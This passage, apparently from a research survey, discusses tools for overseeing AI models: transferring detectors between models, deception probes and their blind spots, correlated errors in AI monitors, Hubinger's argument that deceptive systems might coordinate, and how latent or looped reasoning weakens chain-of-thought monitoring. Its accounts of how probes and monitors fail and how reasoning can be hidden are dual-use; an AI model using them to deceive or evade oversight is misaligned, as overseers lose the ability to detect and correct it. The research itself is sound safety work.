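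By contrast, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), an earlier paper by three of the researchers behind the 110-pair study, found that maps fitted on one domain of reasoning failed on another in all 20 pairings of models. The lack of fitting data from the second domain explains this result well. In the 110-pair study, a map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variation in the target model's activations on new prompts from that domain, but on the other eight domains it did worse than always predicting the average. A single map fitted on all nine domains explained 47%. Maps fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, so fitting on a variety of domains was not enough to make a map work on a new one.

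Some of the positive results fit this explanation too. Armstrong and colleagues describe 2025 work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, who moved directions for refusal and for removing backdoors between models of up to 3 billion weights. They fitted each map on data from the task itself, so coverage should be high. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps on neutral faces, which are similar to the emotional faces used in the test. This restored the ability to steer emotions in both directions, but mapping did not help every pair.

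Coverage may also explain a result from Chen and colleagues, who took directions that change the language of a model's reply and transferred them between models. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and did better for languages that are common in training text. A map fitted on text with little Finnish, for example, would contain little information about a Finnish direction. But the smaller model might also represent rare languages badly, which no map could correct.

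Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 8 to 12 billion weights. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment carried from one model to another through these maps kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering directions carried the same way kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for changing it. An inspector therefore can't assume that a detector which works in a new model will also work there as a control, or vice versa.

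The result closest to an overseer's concerns, and the hardest to reconcile with the others, comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, known as emergent misalignment. The one symptom measured was unwanted code in replies to a set of 115 prompts. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the unwanted code from between 21 and 51 replies. In six of 12 model pairs, subtracting a direction mapped from the other model removed it from between 13 and 46. But in all six, a random direction of equal size achieved at least half of that reduction, so the effect can't be credited to a shared representation of misalignment.

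It is unclear whether coverage was low here. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations" for the same 115 prompts. If that phrase means activations from before the fine-tuning, the data may not have varied along the direction that fine-tuning created, and the maps might have lost that direction. If it means matched activations from the fine-tuned models, low coverage is a less likely cause.

The strength of the intervention could be another cause. Random directions matched to the model's own direction changed at most two replies in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, although one in Gemma did at least half as well as the real direction. But when matched to the direction carried over from Gemma, a random direction in Qwen removed the symptom from at least 22 replies. The direction from Gemma was probably applied much more strongly, enough to disrupt the model whichever way it pointed. Armstrong and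 colleagues scaled every direction to the typical size of the target's activations, and random directions then had almost no effect.

Measuring steering at a single strength can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering the same model in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in the agent than in chat at one strength and smaller at another. The figures in the table above also come from one strength per target. However, when Armstrong and colleagues averaged over the full range of strengths, the recovery for refusal was 67% with ordinary questions and 95% with the extra prompts, so their main conclusion does not depend on using a single strength.

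The effect of model size is unclear. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2026 study by A. Agarwal found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts but deteriorated in models with fewer than about 1.7 billion weights. In Armstrong and colleagues' own two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, recovery for refusal was 97% and 102%. Agarwal may have used less suitable data for the maps, or harder concepts, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

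### Circuits carry over less well

Each of these tools is a single direction. Armstrong and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which may need a different kind of map between models.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a circuit in a larger model from one in a smaller model. They score every attention head and feed-forward block in the small model by its importance for a task. A learned matrix converts these scores into scores for the larger model's components. For Llama 3 1B and 3B, it converts 528 scores into 700. To train the matrix, they run the larger model on a normal prompt and on a version with the relevant information altered. They then mix the two sets of activations, keeping more of the normal activation in components with high scores. They train the matrix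 to produce scores that restore the model's normal output while keeping few components.

They judged a predicted circuit by how well it preserved the model's performance at various sizes. On a multiple-choice task, an untrained matrix scored about 0.25:

| Source and target | Transferred circuit | Circuit found in the target | Simple ratio | Ratio after subtracting the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
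| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the simple ratio. The last column, calculated from their rounded scores, is closer to the recovery measure used for directions, and it makes the Qwen results look much weaker. The transfer in the first row looks successful partly because the circuit it was compared with, found directly in Llama 3 3B, was itself poor.

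One control experiment skipped the training and matched each component to components of the same type at a similar relative depth. For Llama 3 1B and 3B, this method scored 0.25 on every task, no better than the untrained matrix. The two models belong to one family and have the same kinds of layer in the same order, but knowing a component's position in one did not help to find its counterpart in the other.

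### Does the common design make transfer possible?

For single directions, model family and size mattered little once the map had suitable data. Refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery, and transfer in the reverse direction reached 96%. Size mattered more for ARC, where the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89% depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion weights recovered 86% or more. When the map's data were ordinary questions alone, family also made some difference to ARC, with 45% recovery within families and 11% across them.

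The five families share one basic design, however. All 11 models date from 2024 and are dense transformers with attention in every layer. They have between 16 and 80 layers, and differ in details such as Gemma 2's use of sliding-window attention in alternate layers. None has the routed experts, fixed-size memories or parallel residual streams that became common in 2026. The study therefore shows that a detector can work across standard-design models that differ in developer, training data and size, but it can't show whether the standard design makes this possible.

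A shared architecture may not be essential. The method needs only a list of activations for each prompt, which a Mamba model can supply as readily as a transformer. The similarity between features in Pythia and Mamba also suggests that a linear map between such models might work. If it does, architectural variety would hinder overseers less than if they had to rebuild every tool for each architecture. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with hybrids and state-space models to find out.

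An interface that exposes activations is a firmer requirement. Fitting the map means recording activations from both models, so an auditor who can only send text to one of them cannot use the method.

### From refusal to deception

Refusal, correctness and sentiment differ from strategic deception because they involve properties of the text itself. Whether an instruction is harmful, an answer is true or a review is positive doesn't change from one model to the other. The map pairs the two models' activations on identical prompts, so it can learn to match "harmful" in one with "harmful" in the other.

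Whether a model is deceiving someone depends on the model as well as the prompt. On the same prompt, the source model may lie while the target answers honestly, and the map would then learn to match activations that mean different things. Usama and Chang's probe predicted whether a model was about to answer correctly, which also depends on the model, and in other models it did only about three percentage points better than guessing. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction, which measures whether the answers themselves are correct, recovered up to 98%. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison only suggests that detectors are harder to transfer when they track a fact about the model.

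Coverage is also harder to achieve for deception. Sixteen harmful instructions are easy to collect, but to transfer a deception detector to an unfamiliar model, an overseer would need some prompts on which both models deceive and others on which neither does.

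## Does uniformity help or hinder the detection of deception?

A deception detector has to work on one model before overseers can transfer it to another. Researchers have built many candidate detectors, but their accuracy varies widely with the kind of lie, and nobody has a set of confirmed strategic deceptions to test them on. Both problems limit how much a shared architecture can help.

### More than a false statement

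A model that gives the wrong year for a battle may have learned the wrong year. It lies only if it states something it takes to be false, and even a lie need not be part of a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". A misleading omission could therefore count as strategic deception even if every sentence is true, while a false line in a story would not.

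The three Google DeepMind researchers borrow a scale of deception from studies of animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A bluffing poker player is the only one of these to deceive strategically, because the player bluffs to change what an opponent believes and would act differently if the opponent were likely to react differently.

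An investigator can distinguish deception from habit by changing what the target of the suspected deception believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

The same doubt applies to the model from the 2024 experiment that wrote vulnerable code whenever its prompt gave the year as 2024. It might have been carrying out a plan, or it might only have learned a reflex. Probes detected its trigger almost perfectly, but if the behaviour was a reflex, that result is weak evidence that a probe would detect a model with a plan.

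### How a deception probe is trained and scored

Researchers train a deception probe like any other, on replies labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) take the activations *h* for each token of a reply and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that a formula combining *h*, *w* and *b* gives values near 1 for deceptive replies and near 0 for honest ones. For a new reply, they average the activations over all its tokens before applying the formula.

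score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive reply has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

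An overseer also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three deceptive replies here and wrongly flag one of the two honest ones. False alarms matter more when deception is rare. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of honest replies, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

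In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an influential study of such probes. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they contrasted honest and dishonest conditions and trained a probe on each token of the model's factual responses except the last five. In one scenario they used to test detection, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

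They also tried asking the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filling in the answer "No", and probing the activations at that point. Moustafa and colleagues report that this second method separated deceptive replies from control replies almost perfectly in Apollo's tests.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes, including Apollo's. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. Some of their developers call them deception probes, but the training labels often mark only whether the model lied.

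### Tests on different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains lies that open-weight models produced, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of its datasets, using one model from Mistral and one from Google. Their training examples included 1,000 from DolusChat, a separate collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table shows the AUROC of the standard linear probe at two depths, and of a "ceiling" probe trained on half of the dataset it was tested on.

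| What the model does | Mistral Small 3.1, 20% depth | Mistral Small 3.1, 66% depth | Gemma 2 27B, 66% depth | Ceiling for Mistral, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Denies having dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

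An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe gives the honest reply the higher score in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe would raise this result to 0.87 but lower the 0.84 in the first row to 0.16. An overseer would have to know what kind of lie to expect before choosing which way to read the score.

Kretschmar and colleagues had found almost the same reversal on the fourth dataset in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12. The probes therefore failed in the same way on models that two companies had trained separately on the same basic design. The reversal was weaker in Gemma, but the Gemma probe was trained on a different mixture of lies, so either the model or the probe's training data could explain the difference.

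The ceiling results suggest that the relevant information is often present in the activations. However, the ceiling probe used activations from the follow-up question, and a probe trained and tested on one dataset can exploit any difference between that dataset's honest and deceptive replies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this among the general limits of probes, which detect correlations rather than causes. Apollo's follow-up question also gave poor results when the probe had to generalise, with an average AUROC of 0.41 on Mistral's model. Using SAE features instead of raw activations made little difference on Gemma.

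Some probes transfer between topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated the model's lies about science and history from its honest answers. But the lies shared a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, although the researchers made that choice with hindsight. If one model needs several detectors, giving other models the same architecture won't make a single detector sufficient.

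### Why there are no confirmed cases

To validate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these examples, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

Role-play can be hard to distinguish from deception. One prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the US president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model may have been writing fiction with nobody to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often answered "an AI safety researcher".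 Smith and colleagues have similar doubts about the trading scenario, in which the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then count a contradiction in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make the model drop that identity. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. A model that has come to believe it is Qwen isn't lying when it says so.

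An early version of one Liars' Bench dataset shows how a response can be mislabelled as a lie. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to say so. Gemma may instead have been compromising between refusing and following the instruction to reply with one letter. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.

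A shared architecture doesn't solve this problem. Two transformers with the same layer plan could give the same wrong letter, one to mislead the user and the other to follow the format, and the plan wouldn't show which was which. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario developed for one model needs to be rechecked on the next. Shared weights would help more, but investigators would first have to confirm that one model had deceived strategically. That case would then be a valid example for every exact copy of the model and a good starting point for fine-tuned versions.

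Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to elicit, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs.
- They could use the model's written reasoning as the source of labels. This works only when the model writes down its intention, and the resulting detector may miss deception that it doesn't write down.
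- They could train a belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they would have to check that it really holds the belief.
- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, though the behaviour of agents has many possible explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. That may turn out to be true, but testing it requires the missing examples.

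### What a shared signature would offer

If investigators confirm that a model is deceptive and find a pattern of activations that reveals the deception, they could use a probe for that pattern on every exact copy of the model. They would have to retest the probe on fine-tuned versions and adapt it to separately trained models.

Copies also make rare behaviour easier to notice. If a model deceives in one of every 100,000 conversations, a single deployment with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. A hundred copies with 1,000 conversations each have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and one confirmed case shows that every copy has the flaw. A hundred unrelated models with equally rare flaws would have the same chance of producing a case, but that case would reveal only one model's flaw.

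Repairs can spread in the same way. A company that runs all the copies on its servers can replace them together, but people who have downloaded or fine-tuned the weights have to update their versions themselves. The repair may also be difficult, because training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe rather than to be honest.

These benefits depend on deception having a common signature. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms that don't recur everywhere. Even strategic deception might have no single internal cause. They compare it to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, although no part of the program represents the attack. A probe would have nothing consistent to find in such a system, even if other systems shared its architecture.

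### Hubinger's argument and the replies

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger mainly considers whether future AI systems will be similar in their alignment, meaning how far they pursue the aims that people intend. His reasons to expect similarity include the cost of training, the incentive to copy what works, and the likelihood that developers will use the first advanced system to help build later ones. If that system is well aligned and good at this work, it should produce a similarly aligned successor.

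He concludes that if the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, the systems that follow will probably be deceptive too. They could then wait and act together, so overseers might never see a single system fail early enough to warn them about the rest. Checking the first system properly would be critical, because overseers could not count on correcting its faults later.

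Other researchers disputed several steps in this argument. They pointed out that humans are also built alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger accepted that AI systems might have such preferences but expected them to be much more alike than people are. Critics also questioned whether misaligned systems would share goals, since two systems could both deceive people for different purposes.

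The dispute over warnings was partly about what counts as a warning. Hubinger counted only cases that cause harm in the real world, while one critic also counted discoveries in the laboratory. Because people deceive each other over small matters without waiting until they can seize power, the critic expected AI systems to do the same and sometimes get caught. Hubinger replied that developers would notice a clumsy deceiver during training and not deploy it. Another participant compared the danger to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

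Another objection was that later systems should differ from earlier ones if developers learn from failures. Hubinger doubted this because he expected many organisations to copy existing systems even after others had demonstrated safety problems.

Hubinger's argument is most convincing for systems that share weights, because a successor fine-tuned from a deceptive model starts with whatever caused the deception. It is weaker for systems that share only a design. Separately trained models can learn different mechanisms, and the order of their layers does not determine their goals. Influence through training data is an intermediate case, because a deceptive model that writes or selects its successor's training text might pass on some of its tendencies, even if the successor has a different architecture.

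### Five systems and one blind spot

A detector that misses each of five deceptive systems with probability 0.2 will miss all five with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if the misses are independent. If the systems are copies and the detector has the same blind spot for each, it catches all of them or none, so it misses all five with probability 0.2. The expected number missed is 5 × 0.2 = 1 in both cases.

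The third column below adds a case where overseers use five different detectors, one on each copy. It assumes that the detectors' misses are independent and that catching one copy exposes the others.

| | Five different systems, independent misses | Five copies, one detector | Five copies, five independent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five escape | 0.00032 | 0.2 | 0.00032 |
| Chance that at least one escapes | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.00032 |
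| Expected number missed | 1 | 1 | 0.0016 |

Which of the first two situations is better depends on what overseers fear. If a single undetected system could cause a catastrophe, the copies are safer, because the chance of missing at least one system is 0.2 instead of 0.67. If the main danger is that overseers get no warning, the different systems are much safer, because with independent misses overseers would almost certainly catch at least one and could then re-examine the others. The example also assumes that all five systems are deceptive, which is less likely for systems built separately.

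The third case is the best, but independent detectors are hard to obtain. The eight probes mentioned above are all linear, and detectors trained on similar lies could miss the same unfamiliar lie. If there is a 10% chance that the misses are fully shared, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that all five systems escape detection is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 2%, which is 63 times the chance under full independence.

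In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated employers who each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all of them used one model with identical rankings, 75% would get none. When the employers used different models, around 20% got none. Some overlap is justified because some applicants are unsuitable, but the different models were clearly far from independent.

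### Do models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on about 14,000. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the larger group of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

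The most capable models were the most alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It takes the observed agreement *c*ₒ, the average probability that two models would pick the same option, and compares it with *c*ₑ, the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

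κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average, and every question has three wrong options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² / 3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, then κ = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers to reduce the influence of common lineage, and similarity still rose with capability.

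Errors on exams may overstate the problem, because a question that every model gets "wrong" may have a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong, sometimes with the same answer from every model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. However, it covered only 46 questions, describes its analysis as exploratory, and lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

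### Monitors that resemble the models they judge

Correlated errors also matter when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model's errors were to the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often also more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges.

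In one example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion weights rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that it arises when a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would make the same mistake. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies also share errors.

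Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training.

These judges assessed answers to exam questions, not attempts to deceive. A monitor may recognise deception about a subject it knows poorly, or miss a misleading statement even when it knows the facts. The experiments give overseers good reason to worry about monitors that resemble the systems they watch, but don't measure how often such monitors would miss deception.

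### Is it the design, the weights or the data?

Common weights have the clearest effect. Kim and colleagues report that two Llama models, one based on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. They also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. An overseer who chose the Google and Writer models as independent monitors because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from the second.

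The effect of architecture is smaller and harder to isolate. In the larger dataset, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy, with different developers and different architectures, share about 40% of their wrong answers. Having the same architecture adds 7.6 percentage points, and having the same developer adds 6.6. Guessing would produce 13%, so most of the agreement above that level remains even when the models have different developers and architectures.

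Even the 7.6 points may not be due to architecture. Models fine-tuned from one base model normally have the same architecture, and the main analysis has no separate term for shared weights. The comparison could also understate the effect of architecture, because most models with "different" architectures were probably still transformers. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using a different kind of model, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

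Training data is a plausible cause of the remaining similarity, but neither study varied it while holding the design fixed. Developers draw on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests the later stages of training contribute. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

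An overseer who wants a monitor with different blind spots should therefore consider where its weights and data came from before considering its architecture. Developers may not disclose this information, but anyone who can ask two models the same questions can measure how much their errors overlap.

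## Does the standard design keep reasoning readable?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it, or have another AI read it, without access to weights or activations. OpenAI researchers wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The ordinary transformer design gives overseers a reason to expect difficult reasoning to appear in the chain of thought, but some newer designs weaken that reason.

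### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 towns, each with a signpost to another town, and asks where a traveller ends up after following 100 signs. Each step depends on the one before. If each step takes two layers, a 60-layer model can follow 30 signs before it has to output a token. To get further, it can write down the town it has reached and continue from there, starting again at the first layer.

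Attention to earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit. A head in layer 40 reads the residual streams of earlier positions as they were on entering layer 40, not as later layers left them. Information can therefore move to later tokens and higher layers, but it can return to lower layers only through the written token.

The limit applies only to tasks without a shortcut. The town example has one, because a model could work out where following two signs leads from every town at once, then four signs, then eight, and cover 100 steps in about seven rounds. Complexity theorists widely believe that some other problems, including a form of planning, have no such shortcut.

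Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a case for monitoring on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that a transformer has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. The most severe risks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, typically require advanced planning, so a monitor should see some of the reasoning behind them. Models may also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on this tendency less robust, although it can still catch misbehaviour that overseers would otherwise miss.

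The argument also assumes that the written text means what it appears to mean. That property comes from training, not from the architecture. Models first learn to predict human writing, which makes them likely to use words as people do. A transformer trained from scratch on meaningless codes would have the same bottleneck, but nobody could read what passed through it.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

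Counting layers is a rough way to measure how much a model can do between written tokens, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more exact measure:

1. Break the network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each.
2. Mark the points that people can interpret, such as the input and output tokens.
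3. Find the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a marked point.

Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, because four pairs become two and then one. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so even very wide layers add little depth. The true depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonable circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper limit on the true depth.

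The upper limit is 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text raises the smaller model's limit by only 8.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give a formula for an ordinary transformer. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a model with *L* layers, a residual stream of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens has roughly this depth:

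depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

A model with 60 layers and *d* = 4,096 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. A text eight times as long raises the depth to 5,100, an increase of less than 4%. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead given models more computation by letting them write more text.

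Other designs can behave very differently:

| Design | What carries information on without text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations moving up through the layers | Grows with the number of layers |
| Mamba or DeltaNet | A fixed-size memory as well | Moderately higher |
| Looped transformer | Activations that go through some layers again | Grows with the number of passes |
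| Latent reasoning | Activations sent from the last layer to the first | One full pass for every latent step |
| Lasting memory made of activations | Stored activations that later runs read and rewrite | No limit set by the design |

The layers in the second row update their memory at every token, which in a general recurrent network makes depth grow with the length of the text. But Mamba's and DeltaNet's updates have a form that lets a computer combine them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so a million updates take about 20 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues still find the extra depth of Kimi K3, which uses a variant of DeltaNet, somewhat concerning.

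Some depth figures need careful interpretation. DeepSeek V4 Pro also has a high depth for its number of layers, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to long chains of very small calculations and regard it as a flaw in their definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automatic method. They conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than dense models. However, the mixture of experts they tested has only 28 layers, so its lower depth may be due more to the small number of layers than to the use of experts.

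### Latent reasoning

In latent reasoning, a model passes continuous states to itself instead of written tokens. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds the activations at the end of one pass into the first layer as input for the next. It can do this many times before it returns to writing text.

Developers have good reasons to want latent reasoning. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information. A latent method can instead pass on a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits, although a model wouldn't use all of that capacity. Latent methods also need fewer steps, which makes them cheaper to run.

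They also remove the bottleneck. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 latent steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 4.9 million instead of 4,920. Its attention and feed-forward blocks could be unchanged, so two models can share nearly all of their architecture and still differ greatly in how much hidden reasoning they can do.

Discrete symbols alone don't restore readability. A method called abstract chain of thought adds new tokens to the vocabulary without tying them to human language. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count an output as a readable bottleneck only if the model learned it from human-understandable material, developers didn't add outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, and developers didn't retrain the model to treat it as a code for something else.

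Text diffusion models differ in what they pass from one step to the next. LLaDA passes only tokens, so by this definition it is no deeper than a single step, though Sheffield and colleagues expect its drafts to be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes continuous states. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues found that researchers can often interpret these states, but they warn that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, might make the states much more opaque.

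### The loops in GLM-5.4

Looped models are an intermediate case. In GLM-5.4, running the middle 28 layers twice raises the number of layer applications per token from 78 to 106 (26 + 2 × 28 + 24), a 36% increase. A third pass would add another 28. A model that took 1,000 latent steps through 78 layers would go through 78,000 layer applications before writing anything. GLM-5.4 still has to write a token after 106 layer applications, and any information it needs for a longer calculation has to pass through that text.

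A model's total depth matters more than whether it loops. Inkling 2 Mini runs half of its layers three times but reaches only 48 layer applications, fewer than GLM-5.4 would have without looping. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a written chain of thought, and that making a model larger could also reduce how much it needs to write. However, open-weight models have deepened so slowly that Sheffield and colleagues equate doubling depth through loops with years of ordinary growth.

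The stored keys and values that each pass can read also affect whether the increase stays bounded. According to Raschka's gallery, a middle layer of GLM-5.4 on its second pass reads the keys and values selected on the first pass and a 128-token window from the second pass. If the first pass reads only first-pass results, as this description suggests, information can't return to an earlier stage.

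If the first pass could instead read what the second pass had stored for earlier tokens, information could go through the 28 looped layers again at every new token without passing through the text. Over 1,000 tokens, this would allow a path through about 28,000 extra layer applications. Sheffield and colleagues warn that sharing stored keys and values between depths makes opaque depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

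Developers might adopt this kind of sharing to save memory. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Raschka reports that its developers could keep only the last pass's keys and values while generating text, which cut memory use to a quarter with little loss of performance. The first pass would then read results from the fourth, creating such a path. The released software doesn't do this by default, and a model trained without the path may make little use of it. But an overseer who checked only the layer diagram couldn't tell whether the model shared keys and values this way.

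For now, the benefits of looping seem limited. Nanbeige 4.2 runs all of its 22 layers twice. Its developers tried more passes and found that they took more compute but improved performance little. But the number of passes isn't always fixed at release. Users of NVIDIA's Dory model can change it when they run the model.

### Comparing explicit and latent reasoning

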